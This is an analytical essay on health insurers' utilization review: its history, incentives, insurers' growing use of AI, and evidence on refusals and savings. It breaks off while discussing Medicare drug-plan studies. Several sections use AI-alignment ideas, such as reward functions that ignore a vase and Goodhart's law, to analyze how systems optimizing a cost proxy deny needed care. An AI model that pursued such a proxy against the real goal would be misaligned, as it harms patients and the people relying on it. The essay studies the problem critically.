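# What managed care utilization review shows about AI that optimizes an insurer's cost targets

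## How utilization review works and where it came from

In utilization review, a health insurer checks whether the care a doctor recommends is necessary enough to pay for. The practice is routine in American health insurance. After a doctor decides that a patient needs an operation, a scan or another week in hospital, a reviewer working for the insurer compares the case with written rules and approves or denies coverage. The reviewer cannot forbid the treatment, but few people can pay for a knee replacement themselves, so a denial often means the patient goes without it.

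Reviewers apply the standard of medical necessity, the test in the insurance contract or in law that care must meet before the insurer owes payment. This test is only partly medical. Stuart and Stockton (1973), in *Control over the Utilization of Medical Services*, pointed out that hospital review committees of the time used "medical need" to turn down two different things. They rejected treatment with no clinical justification, such as taking out the tonsils of a patient with no history of infection, and treatment in a setting the contract did not cover, such as a hospital stay for tests that an outpatient clinic could do.

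The purpose of review is similarly ambiguous. Employers and insurers wanted appropriate care at a fair price, but appropriateness is hard to measure, while spending appears in the accounts every month. A proxy objective is a measurable target that an organization pursues in place of a goal it cannot easily measure. In utilization review, the usual proxies are spending and denials. An early study of the industry, the Institute of Medicine's *Controlling Costs and Changing Patient Care?* (1989), defined the practice as a way for those who pay for care "to manage health care costs" by influencing doctors' decisions through case-by-case judgments of whether the proposed treatment is appropriate. Under that definition, judging appropriateness is a means to the goal of managing costs. AI systems now do part of the reviewing, and the decades when people did nearly all of it provide evidence of how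 cost targets affect medical decisions and which checks limit that effect.

### One request, step by step

When a surgeon recommends a knee replacement for a 60-year-old woman with arthritis, the surgeon's office checks whether her plan requires approval. If it does, the office submits a request with diagnosis and procedure codes, the X-ray report, and notes on the treatments she has already tried. The insurer has no direct access to her medical record, so it depends on this summary. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* reports that non-clinical staff often write these requests. A request can therefore fail because it lacks documentation, even when the operation is warranted. Some offices now use generative AI to extract relevant passages from the record and draft the request.

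An intake clerk at the insurer opens a case, confirms that the patient is a member and that her plan covers the operation, and attaches the documents. Insurers have begun to automate this work. In the winter of 2024–25, sixteen states surveyed 93 health insurers, most of them large, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of state insurance regulators, compiled the answers. In the resulting *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, several companies describe using or considering intake tools, including one that would extract the patient's details from an incoming record and match them to the right request.

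The file then goes to a nurse, who works from written criteria. For a knee replacement, these typically require X-ray evidence of advanced arthritis, pain that limits ordinary activity, and some months of physiotherapy, medication or injections that did not help enough. If the file meets every criterion, the nurse approves it, and most requests are settled at this stage. Some insurers have software review requests first. One told the regulators that it designed its model to approve a request or send it to a human, and never to deny one. Another described a tool that finds clinical information in scanned documents and displays it for a clinician, who must review and edit the output.

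If the nurse cannot approve a request, it goes to a physician reviewer, who reads the file and may discuss it with the surgeon by phone, which is called a peer-to-peer review. In a December 2025 American Medical Association poll of 1,000 physicians, only 24% said that qualified clinicians consistently do the reviews, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs remain skeptical of insurers' pledge to ease prior auth*. Insurers refuse these physicians' requests, so the poll is probably a better measure of their frustration than of reviewers' credentials.

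The reviewer approves the request, refuses it, or approves less than was requested, such as one night in hospital when the surgeon asked for three. The deadline depends on the type of plan. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that receive a fixed payment per member to provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal program for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. Since the start of 2026, these plans have had seven days to answer a routine request and 72 hours for an urgent one, under a rule described in Medical Economics' *Prior authorization* (2025).

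Insurers approve most requests. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% between 2019 and 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy. But denial rates vary widely among insurers, from 2% to 25% in 2025, according to *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026). Differences in patients or in which services need approval could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

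If the answer is no, the surgeon's office can resubmit with better documents, or the patient can appeal. The first appeal goes to the insurer. The next, called external review, goes to a reviewer independent of the insurer. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 opened external review to everyone with private coverage, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Patients and doctors now use AI in appeals too, drafting letters from the medical record and the plan's rules. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) also describes tools that help doctors identify the denials an insurer is most likely to reverse.

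### Before, during and after treatment

The knee request is an example of prior authorization, where review comes before treatment and payment depends on the insurer's approval. Concurrent review takes place while the patient is in care, and retrospective review takes place after treatment, once the bill has arrived.

The Institute of Medicine opened its report with examples of patients whose care was reviewed. A woman scheduled for gallbladder surgery had prior review. The reviewer approved the operation and the hospital stay but asked why she had to come in two days early. She lived in the same town and could have her tests as an outpatient, so the surgeon agreed to admit her on the day of the operation. A man recovering from a heart attack had concurrent review, in which the reviewer phoned the hospital every third day to ask whether he still needed to be there. His treatment did not change,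 but his doctor resented the red tape, and the patient worried that the plan might not pay for part of his stay. For a girl on a ventilator, a case manager arranged a move home, with two shifts of nurses a day and a check of the house's wiring. The employer agreed to pay for things the plan did not normally cover, because home care was cheaper than the hospital and better for the family. These cases make it plausible that review can cut waste without hurting anyone, but the committee offered them as illustrations, so they don't show how often review goes well.

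Retrospective review is the oldest form of utilization review, and it makes people unhappy because a denial leaves the patient or the hospital with a bill for care that has already happened. Prior review mostly avoids this, but a mistaken refusal means the patient is treated late or not at all. Even after approving care, the insurer can refuse the claim if the information behind the approval was seriously wrong or if the contract excludes the service. In 1989 the Institute of Medicine thought that both these reversals and outright refusals to preauthorize were rare. That description of refusals no longer fits an insurer that denies a quarter of its requests.

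### The problem review was meant to solve

Under fee-for-service payment, an insurer pays a doctor or hospital separately for each visit, test and operation. A doctor earns more by providing more services, and an insured patient pays only a small part of the price, so neither has much reason to ask whether the next test is worth its cost. American health spending rose from 5.9% of gross national product in 1965 to 11.1% in 1987, and employers paid for a growing share of it.

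Research suggesting that much medical spending brought no benefit made a stronger case for second-guessing doctors than high spending alone. The Institute of Medicine's *Origins of Utilization Management* (1989), the history chapter of the same report, brings this research together. The health researcher John Wennberg and others compared small geographic areas and often found that doctors in one performed a given procedure two to four times as often as doctors in another. Other researchers audited medical records against explicit criteria and judged only 35% of carotid endarterectomies (operations to clear the arteries that supply the brain) appropriate. They also found that a third or more of coronary angiographies and bypass operations may have gone to patients for whom the risk equaled or exceeded the expected benefit. Together, the studies suggested that perhaps a quarter to a third of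 medical services did little or no good.

Variation in care between areas does not show which area's rate is right, or even that either is wrong. When a Minnesota insurer looked into a rural county with 80% more hospital stays for heart attacks than the state average, epidemiologists found evidence that the county had more heart disease. Estimates of waste also varied widely by place and method. Stuart and Stockton cite studies that put the unnecessary share of hospital days at 6.8% in Michigan and 20% among Blue Cross patients in Indiana, and a Pennsylvania task force that found fault with the stays of nearly half of 10,000 Medicaid patients. A congressional subcommittee estimated that 2 million operations a year were unnecessary by extrapolating from early research on second opinions, a kind of projection that researchers disavowed.

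Still, even the low estimates are well above zero, and the carotid result alone is bad enough to justify some outside check. The harder problem is that knowing a quarter of care is useless does not help a reviewer identify which care that is.

### From hospital committees to hired reviewers

The first reviewers were largely the doctors' own colleagues. Some hospitals set up committees to look for unnecessary stays, and by the early 1960s more than 60 Blue Cross plans (nonprofit insurers that had begun by covering hospital bills) had programs to check whether admissions were appropriate. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it required participating hospitals to have such committees. The same law barred federal officials from supervising the practice of medicine. Costs soon far exceeded the forecasts, and by 1970 a Senate document described this kind of review as "more form than substance."

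Congress tried again in 1972 with professional standards review organizations, local physician-controlled bodies meant to set standards for hospital care and review cases against them. These organizations had little power to penalize anyone, and most delegated the reviews back to the hospitals. Congress replaced them in 1982 with statewide organizations, many of which also reviewed care for private employers. As each arrangement fell short, review shifted further from the doctor's colleagues toward whoever was paying.

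The Health Maintenance Organization Act of 1973 tried to change the financial incentive to provide more care. A health maintenance organization, or HMO, collects a fixed sum per member and provides care through its own network, so an extra operation costs it money. HMOs are the most restrictive common form of managed care, which is insurance that steers or limits care through networks, payment incentives and utilization review. The act offered federal grants and required large employers that provided insurance to give workers the option of an HMO, according to Medical Economics. Between 1976 and 1988, the number of HMOs grew from 175 to over 600, and their membership grew from 6 million to over 32 million. Their members used 5% to 35% less hospital care than people under fee-for-service, although part of that gap may exist because healthier people were more willing to join.

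Employers who kept fee-for-service plans came to use review through self-insurance, which means paying workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a federal law on employee benefits, displaces many state laws and limits what members of employer plans can recover. Under ERISA, self-insured employers are exempt from state rules on what a plan must cover. Among companies in one 1986 survey, the share that self-insured had risen from 19% to 59% in six years. Self-insured employers keep whatever money review saves, and private firms emerged to sell them the service, much of it by telephone.

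The practice spread fast. In 1983, 14% of corporate plans required approval before a non-emergency hospital admission. In 1988, 95 of 100 large firms had such programs. The two surveys sampled different employers, so the comparison overstates the change somewhat. But estimates of the share of employees under such programs also rose, from 5% in 1984 to at least half by the end of the decade.

Doctors and hospitals were in a poor position to resist utilization review. Hospital occupancy fell from 76% in 1980 to 65% in 1987, and hospitals with empty beds could not easily refuse to deal with reviewers. The Institute of Medicine thought private review requirements had first appeared where employers had the most bargaining power, for example at manufacturers such as Caterpillar with large plants in smaller cities. Review spread without good evidence that it worked. A speaker at a 1964 conference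 complained that "specific data are lacking," and the Institute's committee made much the same complaint 25 years later, by which time nearly every large employer had bought review services.

By the mid-1990s, HMOs had more than 50 million members and managed care was the normal form of job-based insurance. Public anger forced a partial retreat at the end of the decade, but utilization review continued. Much of it now takes place in Medicare Advantage. Goldsmith's *Managed Care History Part III* puts the program's enrollment at 34.6 million in November 2024. A plan on a fixed payment has the same incentive as an HMO to limit the care it covers, because it spends less when it covers less.

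### How widely insurers use AI

The most detailed figures come from the NAIC survey, in which 78 of the 93 insurers (84%) said they used AI for some purpose. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a memo from the regulators behind the survey, notes that its broad definition of AI included generalized linear models, a statistical method that insurers have used for decades. Some of the insurers counted as AI users may therefore not be using anything very new.

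Use of AI for any one task is lower, and the reported percentages for prior authorization differ even though they come from the same answers. Mello and colleagues give 37%, which counts the 18 insurers that had AI in production for prior authorization and the 16 more that expected to within a year, out of all 93. Humphreys gives 29%, which counts only the 18, as a share of the insurers that were using AI for this task or planning to. Those 18 are 19% of all the insurers.

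| Task | Already in use | In use or expected within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization, severity and quality management | 42 (45%) | 52 (56%) |
| Fraud detection | 42 (45%) | 52 (56%) |
| Claims adjudication | 31 (33%) | 41 (44%) |
| Prior authorization | 18 (19%) | 34 (37%) |

(Insurers could choose more than one answer, so the right-hand column may count a few of them twice.)

Even the 19% figure is uncertain. When the regulators asked separately about policies for individuals, 29 of 76 insurers said they were already using AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, more than the 18 that had reported using it for prior authorization at all. Between a fifth and two-fifths of insurers seems a reasonable guess for early 2025.

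Only 4 of the 76 had AI in production to review requests for denial. That asymmetry is a real but limited safeguard. A request that software does not approve goes to a person, but that person may be reading a summary that software wrote. Mello and colleagues worry that such summaries give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer.

Newer figures are higher but less reliable. AJMC's *Artificial Intelligence Grows Across Health Care, Led by Administrative Processes* (2026) reports that the 2025 CAQH Index, an industry survey, found nearly 60% of medical plans using AI, with more than two-thirds using it for prior authorization. The second figure must be a share of the plans that use AI, which would mean roughly 40% of all medical plans use it for prior authorization. Rosanes (2026), in *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it*, cites a survey in which 97% of payers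 were using or piloting AI in the summer of 2026. The survey reached just 70 executives, from payers and providers combined, and one of its two publishers, Cotiviti, sells automated claims review to insurers.

The industry aims to issue at least 80% of electronic prior authorization approvals in real time by 2027, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *How payers are ‘embracing AI’s benefits’*. Approvals that fast leave no time for a nurse to read the file. The schedule looks optimistic. Heath (2026) reports in *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* that federal rules require many insurers to have electronic connections for these requests running by January 1, 2027, and that few were ready as of mid-November.

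## Theory: why a cost target drifts away from appropriate care

The cost target in utilization review starts with the insurance premium. An insurer sets the premium before it knows what its members' care will cost, then has to keep spending below it. Frankford (1999), in *Regulating Managed Care*, argued that American health insurers competed largely on premiums, to the extent they competed at all. A self-insured employer has no premium to hold down, but it can judge the review firm it hires by whether the employer's medical bills fall.

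At companies with shareholders, investors add to the pressure. Wendell Potter, who had run corporate communications for a large insurer, told a House subcommittee that stock analysts watch the medical-loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to medical claims (Potter and Peeno, 2009, *Testimony Of Wendell Potter and Dr. Linda Peeno*). He said he had seen a company's stock fall 20% or more in a day after its ratio rose from 77.9% to 79.4%. Across the seven largest for-profit insurers, the average ratio fell from 85.3% in 1998 to 81.6% in 2008. Denials may explain little of that fall, because an insurer can also lower the ratio by raising premiums or driving away customers with high medical bills, and Potter accused the industry of both. Still, executives who answer for this ratio every quarter have a reason to value a department that reduces spending on claims.

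### From the department to the doctor

Linda Peeno, a physician, reviewed hospital admissions for Humana in the late 1980s for about $50 an hour. In a 2007 Democracy Now! interview, *HMO Whistleblower Dr. Linda Peeno on the Subordination of Healthcare*, she recalled that Humana asked at her job interview whether she could be tough and told her to keep a 10% denial rate. Reviewers later heard that whoever had the highest denial rate would get a Christmas bonus. She quit about a month before anyone could collect it.

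A denial quota is set before anyone has read the requests, so it does not depend on how many are unjustified. Suppose the quota is 10%. If only 4% of a month's requests are unjustified, a reviewer can meet it only by refusing care that patients need. If 25% are unjustified, the reviewer can meet it and still approve many unjustified requests.

Peeno became known for her May 1996 testimony at a hearing published as the House Commerce Committee's *Contract issues and quality standards for managed care* (1996). A long extract in the Congressional Record (1999) begins with her confession that in the spring of 1987 she caused a man's death by denying him a heart operation. The denial, she said, saved the company half a million dollars and helped her career. Whenever she had moral qualms, she was to remember, "I am not denying care, I am only denying payment."

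In an account published by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for single-payer insurance, Peeno said that the patient met all the criteria for a transplant and that Humana employees searched his contract until they found a loophole. If the contract really did exclude the operation, the problem was a contract that failed to cover what the patient needed, rather than a wrongful denial, which means a refusal of care that meets the plan's own rules. The claims about the quota and the bonus also rest on her word, and she says that Humana later played down the story. She moved to a nonprofit HMO owned by hospitals and found that it worked in much the same way, which counts against blaming shareholders alone.

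Since 1996, California Health and Safety Code § 1399.56 has barred health plans from basing a claims reviewer's pay on the number or cost of services the reviewer denies, or on a percentage of the amount cut from a claim. The ban does not mention bonuses based on company earnings, which Peeno told Congress in 2009 may have replaced direct bonuses for denials, with the same results.

Insurers can also pass the target to the doctor who treats the patient. In *Managed Care, Utilization Review, and Financial Risk Shifting*, Randall (1993) saw utilization review and financial risk as two parts of one system, in which review lets the insurer direct care and financial risk makes doctors comply. The main form of risk is capitation, a fixed monthly payment for each member, however much care the member uses. A doctor who receives $50 a month for each of 1,000 patients has $600,000 a year, and if the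 contract makes the doctor responsible for scans, every scan comes out of that sum. A plan can also withhold part of each fee and return it only if spending stays under a target, or pay a year-end bonus out of unspent money. The Supreme Court considered a bonus arrangement of this kind in *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000). Doctors under these contracts may decide not to request a scan, in which case the insurer has no denial to record.

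Capitation affects companies too. In *Between You and Your Doctor*, the written version of her testimony, Peeno (2009) described insurers that paid subcontractors a fixed sum to manage one disease or one type of care. In some cases the subcontractor used a stricter definition of medical necessity than the one in the patient's contract and did not disclose it.

### Paying for what can be counted

Economists call someone who delegates work a principal and the person who does it an agent. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) covers agents who have several tasks, some of which the principal can measure better than others. For example, a nurse with ten minutes left for a file can look for a criterion the patient fails or phone the surgeon's office for a missing X-ray report. If her department counts denials, only looking for a failed criterion improves her numbers.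 A bonus for denials therefore leads her to make fewer calls, and a bigger bonus makes the problem worse.

This model explains why an employer might sensibly pay a fixed wage even when it has a good measure of output. Peeno's hourly pay at Humana was this kind of contract. The 10% expectation undid much of the benefit, because a reviewer who fears losing her job has an incentive to deny even without a bonus.

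The theory of incomplete contracts addresses the related problem that nobody can write down everything they want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that people cannot foresee every situation, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some things. An insurance contract cannot list every combination of patient and treatment, so it promises "medically necessary" care and leaves someone to work out what that means. One HMO contract, which Representative Greg Ganske read to the House in 1999, defined it as the "shortest, least expensive or least intense level of treatment," as determined by the plan. Ganske, a former reconstructive surgeon, pointed out that this wording would allow a plan to give a child with a cleft palate a piece of plastic to fill the hole instead of an operation to close it.

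The standard answer in this theory is that the right to fill such gaps should go to the party whose unwritten decisions matter most to the joint result. In medicine that is plausibly the doctor, but a doctor paid fee-for-service has a reason to fill every gap with more treatment. If the insurer has the right instead, the bias is toward less treatment.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behavior, is incomplete for the same reasons that contracts are. In their example, a robot earns points for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the formula doesn't account for vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, because law, custom and conscience fill in what the contract omits.

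In utilization review, a nurse or doctor can see that the criteria make no sense for a particular patient and depart from them. Peeno's career suggests that this check was real but weak. She left Humana, but only after about nine months, and she testified that the dying man's "faceless distance" had soothed her conscience. Software that scores files against a cost target lacks this check unless its designers build one in.

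Putting a doctor at the end of the process may not restore clinical judgment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the practical capacity to do so. Press reporting on Cigna, filed as testimony with the North Dakota Legislature (2025), quotes a former company doctor who said that signing off on 50 denials took 10 seconds. At a fifth of a second per claim, that doctor had only formal authority over the decisions.

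### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it, and utilization review has plausible examples of all four.

*Regressional* failure occurs because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players on height alone. A request may be expensive because it is wasteful or because the patient is very sick, so an insurer that targets the most expensive requests will include both kinds. This is the easiest failure to correct, because the insurer can adjust for how sick the patient is.

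*Extremal* failure occurs when optimization goes beyond the range in which the proxy worked. Shorter hospital stays were a sign of efficiency when insurers first cut days that patients spent waiting for tests they could have had as outpatients. But later cuts sent mothers home within a day of giving birth. Ganske cited a 1997 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that found that babies discharged that early had a higher risk of jaundice, dehydration and dangerous infections.

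*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes the *causal* variety as one in which changing the proxy may fail to change the goal because the proxy does not cause the goal. Members who get good preventive care may have low medical bills, but cutting their bills does not make them healthy. Peeno described a young man with head and spinal cord injuries whose plan limited rehabilitation to 90 days from the date of injury. He was in a coma until the 90 days ran out. He ended up in a nursing home at the state's expense, so the plan's low spending on him reflected neither good health nor a real saving.

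*Adversarial* failure comes from people who exploit the measure. Doctors can do this by gaming, which means changing what they report to a reviewer when the patient's condition hasn't changed. Insurers can also make their denial rates look better. Peeno told Congress about a health plan whose doctors phoned for informal rulings and then ordered only the tests the plan would approve, so the refusals stayed out of the records.

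How bad this gets depends partly on the size of the worst errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that it depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. In some cases, pushing the measure further merely becomes useless. When very large gaps are common enough (a long-tailed distribution), pushing it further can damage the goal. I would expect—

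without good data, since harm is much harder to observe than spending—denials to be long-tailed. Most cost the patient little, and a few are fatal. Potter testified that 10% of the population accounts for two-thirds of health spending, so the refusals that save the most money tend to fall on very sick people.

Manheim and Garrabrant add that these effects grow as more power goes into optimizing the proxy, so they think AI makes the problem more serious. A department of nurses can pursue a 10% quota only crudely, whereas software can search thousands of services for the ones where refusals save the most money.

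### Savings come first and harm comes later

If an insurer refuses a knee replacement to a 60-year-old woman, it saves the money that quarter. The harm builds up over years, as she walks less and perhaps falls. She moves to Medicare at 65, and may change jobs and insurers before then. Suppose 20% of members leave a plan each year. After five years only 33% remain, so a treatment that prevents $10,000 of care in the fifth year is worth about $3,300 to the insurer that pays for it.

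HMOs had this problem early. According to Peeno, their founders meant them to save money through prevention and early treatment, but those savings took years, and companies turned to whatever produced immediate profits.

Harm is also scattered across many patients and doctors, and few of them can see a pattern. Frankford noted that the plan report cards of the 1990s covered perhaps eight topics, such as childhood immunization and prenatal care, and that most plans were too small for valid statistics on anything more detailed. Any harm would show up in the data a year or more after it happened. Insurers held the records that could reveal a pattern, so they could dismiss the cases in the newspapers as anecdotes.

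### When reviewing a service pays

An insurer gains from reviewing a service when:

**price of the service × (denials that stand + requests deterred) > cost of reviews + cost of appeals**

The deterrence effect is the drop in requests because doctors know an insurer will review them. The numbers below are invented to show how the parts fit together.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests for a service and denies 50. Patients appeal 5 of the denials and win 4, so 46 stand. Review also deters doctors from sending another 30 requests, so the insurer avoids paying for 76 services in total. Handling the 5 appeals costs it $1,000, at $200 each.

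If a review costs $40 of staff time, the total bill is $41,000, and review saves money only on services that cost more than $539. The insurer would review a $1,200 scan but not a $90 blood test. If software cuts that $40 to 5 cents, the total bill falls to $1,050 and the threshold to about $14. The blood test is then worth reviewing, as are most other medical services.

| Cost per review | Threshold if patients appeal 10% of denials | Threshold if patients appeal every denial |
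|---|---|---|
| $40 | $539 | $1,250 |
| 5 cents | $14 | $251 |

The figures in the right-hand column are based on the assumption that patients still win four appeals in five. When a review costs $40, that cost is the main reason insurers don't review cheap services. It can even lead an insurer to abandon much of its review, as UnitedHealthcare did in 1999. When a review costs 5 cents, it no longer deters insurers, and appeals become the main cost. AI tools that help patients appeal could therefore do a lot to discourage review of cheap services, unless insurers also automate their handling of appeals. If handling an appeal cost $5, the threshold would be under $8 even if patients appealed every denial.

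A cost of a few cents is plausible. At $150 an hour, 10 seconds of the Cigna doctor's time would cost 42 cents, or less than a cent per denial, plus whatever the company spent on software.

The insurer's calculation leaves out what review costs everyone else. Reviewing the $90 blood test at 5 cents per request saves the insurer $5,790 per 1,000 requests. If each request takes $10 of staff time at the doctor's office, doctors spend $10,000. Review then wastes money overall even if all 76 of the avoided tests were useless, before counting any harm to patients.

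### The case for expecting better

Members pay for waste through their premiums, so a cost target is partly in their interest. Many people would choose a stricter plan if the savings were large enough. Utilization review was also meant to correct fee-for-service payment, which used the number of services as a proxy for appropriate care, and that was a bad proxy too.

Capitation can also look better in theory than it does in Peeno's testimony. One solution to an incomplete contract is to "sell the firm to the agent," which means giving the decision-maker all the gains and losses from their decisions. A medical group that receives a fixed payment for a patient's care over 20 years has good reason to prevent a stroke, but much less reason if the patient is likely to leave within two years.

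Competition could discipline insurers even if most buyers know little. Frankford set out the standard argument that a seller who can't tell informed customers from ignorant ones has to treat them all well enough to keep the informed ones. He thought the argument failed in managed care because plans hid their denials and could tell which buyers were sophisticated, and because even large employers complained that managed care was a "black box." He was a firm critic of competitive insurance, and he was writing in 1999. Insurers' denial rates became public in 2026, so buyers can now see at least some of what was hidden.

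Software that makes review cheap enough to check a $90 test can also approve the test in seconds, and insurers told state regulators that they used AI to approve requests far more often than to deny them. Faster approval is a clear improvement for patients who would have been approved anyway. It also reduces the insurer's savings from deterrence, to the extent that doctors were holding back requests because of the paperwork and the wait. An insurer that makes approval effortless is therefore giving up some money, which is decent evidence that it isn't pursuing the cost target alone.

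### Predictions

These arguments can be wrong, and several of their predictions are testable:

- As the cost of a review falls, insurers should start reviewing cheaper services. If they automate widely and their lists of services that need approval keep shrinking, something other than the cost of reviewing was holding them back.
- Denials should cluster where care is expensive and the need for it is hard to verify. Skilled nursing care fits so far. A letter to Humana from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) cites a federal finding that the company denied 13.5% of requests for it, roughly twice the overall denial rate in Medicare Advantage. The figures cover different insurers and perhaps different years, so the comparison is rough.
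- Insurers should be stricter about treatments with distant benefits when members are likely to leave soon. Denials of knee replacements should rise as patients approach 65. If they don't, turnover matters less than the theory implies.
- Reviewers who earn more by denying more should have higher denial rates than reviewers on flat pay, and should lose more of their appeals. Medicare's WISeR pilot, which pays vendors a share of the savings, offers a chance to check.
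- Where regulators publish denial rates, some refusals should move to places the rates don't count, such as withdrawn requests and informal phone rulings.
- If competition works, plans with high published denial rates should lose members or start approving more.

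## Trials and natural experiments: what review did to care and spending

Review can save an insurer money through refusals and deterrence. A controlled experiment in New York City in 1989 separated the two and is probably still the cleanest test of the effect of refusals alone.

### The New York City experiment

*Effect of Utilization Review in a Fee-for-Service Health Insurance Plan* (Rosenberg, Allen and colleagues, 1995) compared two groups of patients. For 3,702 people, reviewers worked as usual and could refuse coverage. The other 3,743 had sham review, in which reviewers approved everything. Patients, doctors and hospitals did not know about the difference.

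Sham review works like a placebo. Doctors in both groups faced the same paperwork and had the same reason to fear a refusal, so neither group included the requests that doctors dropped to avoid the trouble. The groups differed only in what reviewers did with the requests that arrived, so a gap between them measures the effect of the reviewers' decisions, not deterrence.

People under real review had 1,255 of the procedures that needed a second opinion, against 1,365 under sham review, or about 7% fewer per person (P=0.02, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time). Rosenberg and colleagues found no other difference in patterns of care. One positive result among several measures is weaker evidence than it would be alone. With ten independent measures, for example, there is an 18% chance that at least one reaches that level by luck. But we would expect refusals to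 affect these procedures, so the reduction is probably real.

Payments averaged $7,355 per person under real review and $6,858 under sham review, a difference of about 7% (P=0.06). A few very expensive patients can shift an average that much, so the difference doesn't establish that refusals raised spending. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the P value, runs from a saving of roughly $20 per person to an extra cost of roughly $1,000. Even a 1% saving from refusals, about $69 per person, falls outside that range.

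The experiment had no group without review, so it cannot show how much, if anything, deterrence saved. It may also understate the effect of refusals, because a doctor whose request was refused under real review might have been more cautious with the next patient, who could have been in the sham group. The counts do not show whether the procedures that refusals prevented were necessary.

Refusals may have achieved so little partly because reviewers were lenient. Relias Media's *URs may not adhere to criteria, study finds* summarizes a 1997 study in which Kleinman, Boyd and Heritage compared reviewers' recommendations with the written criteria the reviewers were supposed to apply. The criteria supported 29% of the proposed operations, but the reviewers approved 78%, including all of those that met the criteria and about seven in ten of those that did not. Perhaps the surgeons had good explanations,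 or perhaps the reviewers disliked refusing colleagues. Software that applied the same criteria literally would have refused 71% of the operations, compared with the reviewers' 22%, so the New York result may be a poor guide to automated review.

### The savings that companies reported

Employers had bought review because of reports of much larger effects. *Impact of Prior Review Programs* (1989), a chapter of an Institute of Medicine report, collects many of these figures. Most of the available reports were marketing materials, press releases and documents that review firms had prepared for clients. The table compares the reported changes in hospital days with changes among people who had no review, where those were measured.

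| Program | Change with review | Change without review |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Cross and Blue Shield of North Carolina, pilot | −37% | No comparison |
| Aerospace company, two years | −34% | No comparison |
| Food and chemical company, two years | −33% | No comparison |
| Deere & Company, three years | −21% | No comparison |
| Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Massachusetts, 1983–85 | −24% | −12% |
| A review firm's client, matched with similar groups | −14% | −7% |
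| Aetna, with statistical controls | −4% | −2% |

In all three programs with a comparison group, hospital use also fell among people without review, by about half as much. Hospital use was dropping across the country as surgery moved to outpatient clinics and insurers changed how they paid hospitals. A simple before-and-after study counts that decline as an effect of review. Deere estimated that it saved $11 for every dollar it spent on review, but during the same period it also added HMOs to its benefits and sent staff to hospitals to discuss their use of beds.

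RCA ran a better test in 1985, when it introduced review and related programs for about half of its employees and kept the old plan for the rest. Net benefit costs fell 4% for employees in the new programs and rose 6% for the others, and the company estimated a return of four dollars for every dollar spent. The large difference in costs reflects the whole package of programs, not just review.

The most careful early studies were Feldstein, Wickizer and Wheeler (1988) and a companion paper by Wickizer and colleagues (1989). They analyzed one insurer's claims from 1984 to 1986, adjusting for differences in employees, local markets and benefits. According to the Institute of Medicine, they concluded that review reduced admissions by 13%, hospital days by 11% and total medical spending by 6%. The reduction happened once, and spending then grew about as fast as before.

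The savings were concentrated among employers whose workers had used a lot of hospital care before review began. Employers with low use saw no significant savings. Review could produce this pattern by removing waste, since high-use employers would have had more of it, but so could regression to the mean. An employer that buys review after an unusually expensive year will probably spend less the next year, whatever the reviewers do. The study's adjustments may not have removed this problem.

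Some of the care also moved to places that reviewers did not check. After Blue Cross of Greater Philadelphia made review part of its contract with local hospitals, inpatient days fell 23% at those hospitals and rose 28% at hospitals outside the agreement, most of which were specialized, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Scheffler and colleagues (1988) studied Blue Cross plans and linked review during a hospital stay to lower inpatient payments and higher outpatient payments, with no statistically significant change in the total. *Utilization management as a cost-containment strategy* (1992) concluded that, across the field, hospital review reduced bed days but had limited effect on total costs because the use of unmanaged services grew.

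The Institute of Medicine's committee found "relatively little rigorous empirical evidence" on utilization review, but thought the flawed studies were fairly consistent with one another. The studies suggested a sharp initial drop in hospital use, more outpatient care, briefly slower growth in costs per employee, and no long-term reduction in the growth of medical spending. Review of whether a procedure was necessary, as opposed to whether the patient needed a hospital bed, was mostly too new to have been studied.

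The 6% saving and the New York result can both be right. Feldstein and colleagues compared review with no review, so their estimate includes savings from requests that doctors never made, while the New York experiment left those out. If both are right, nearly all of the saving came from deterring requests, which would fit the committee's impression that outright refusals were rare in the 1980s. But the 6% may instead partly reflect differences between employers that bought review and those that did not, and 1980s data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

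### Prior authorization for drugs

Medicare's drug benefit, Part D, has since provided a much better comparison of review with no review. Private insurers run the plans, and Medicare assigns many low-income members to a plan at random if they do not choose one. The plans differ in which drugs need prior authorization. Of the nine New York plans eligible for these assignments in 2009, four covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor without restrictions, two required prior authorization, and three did not cover it.

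*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) used data from 2007 to 2015 to compare people in the same region and year whose assigned plans had different coverage rules for the same drug. About 91% of people stayed in the plan Medicare picked for them. They paid almost nothing for any covered drug, so differences in price could not explain differences in use.

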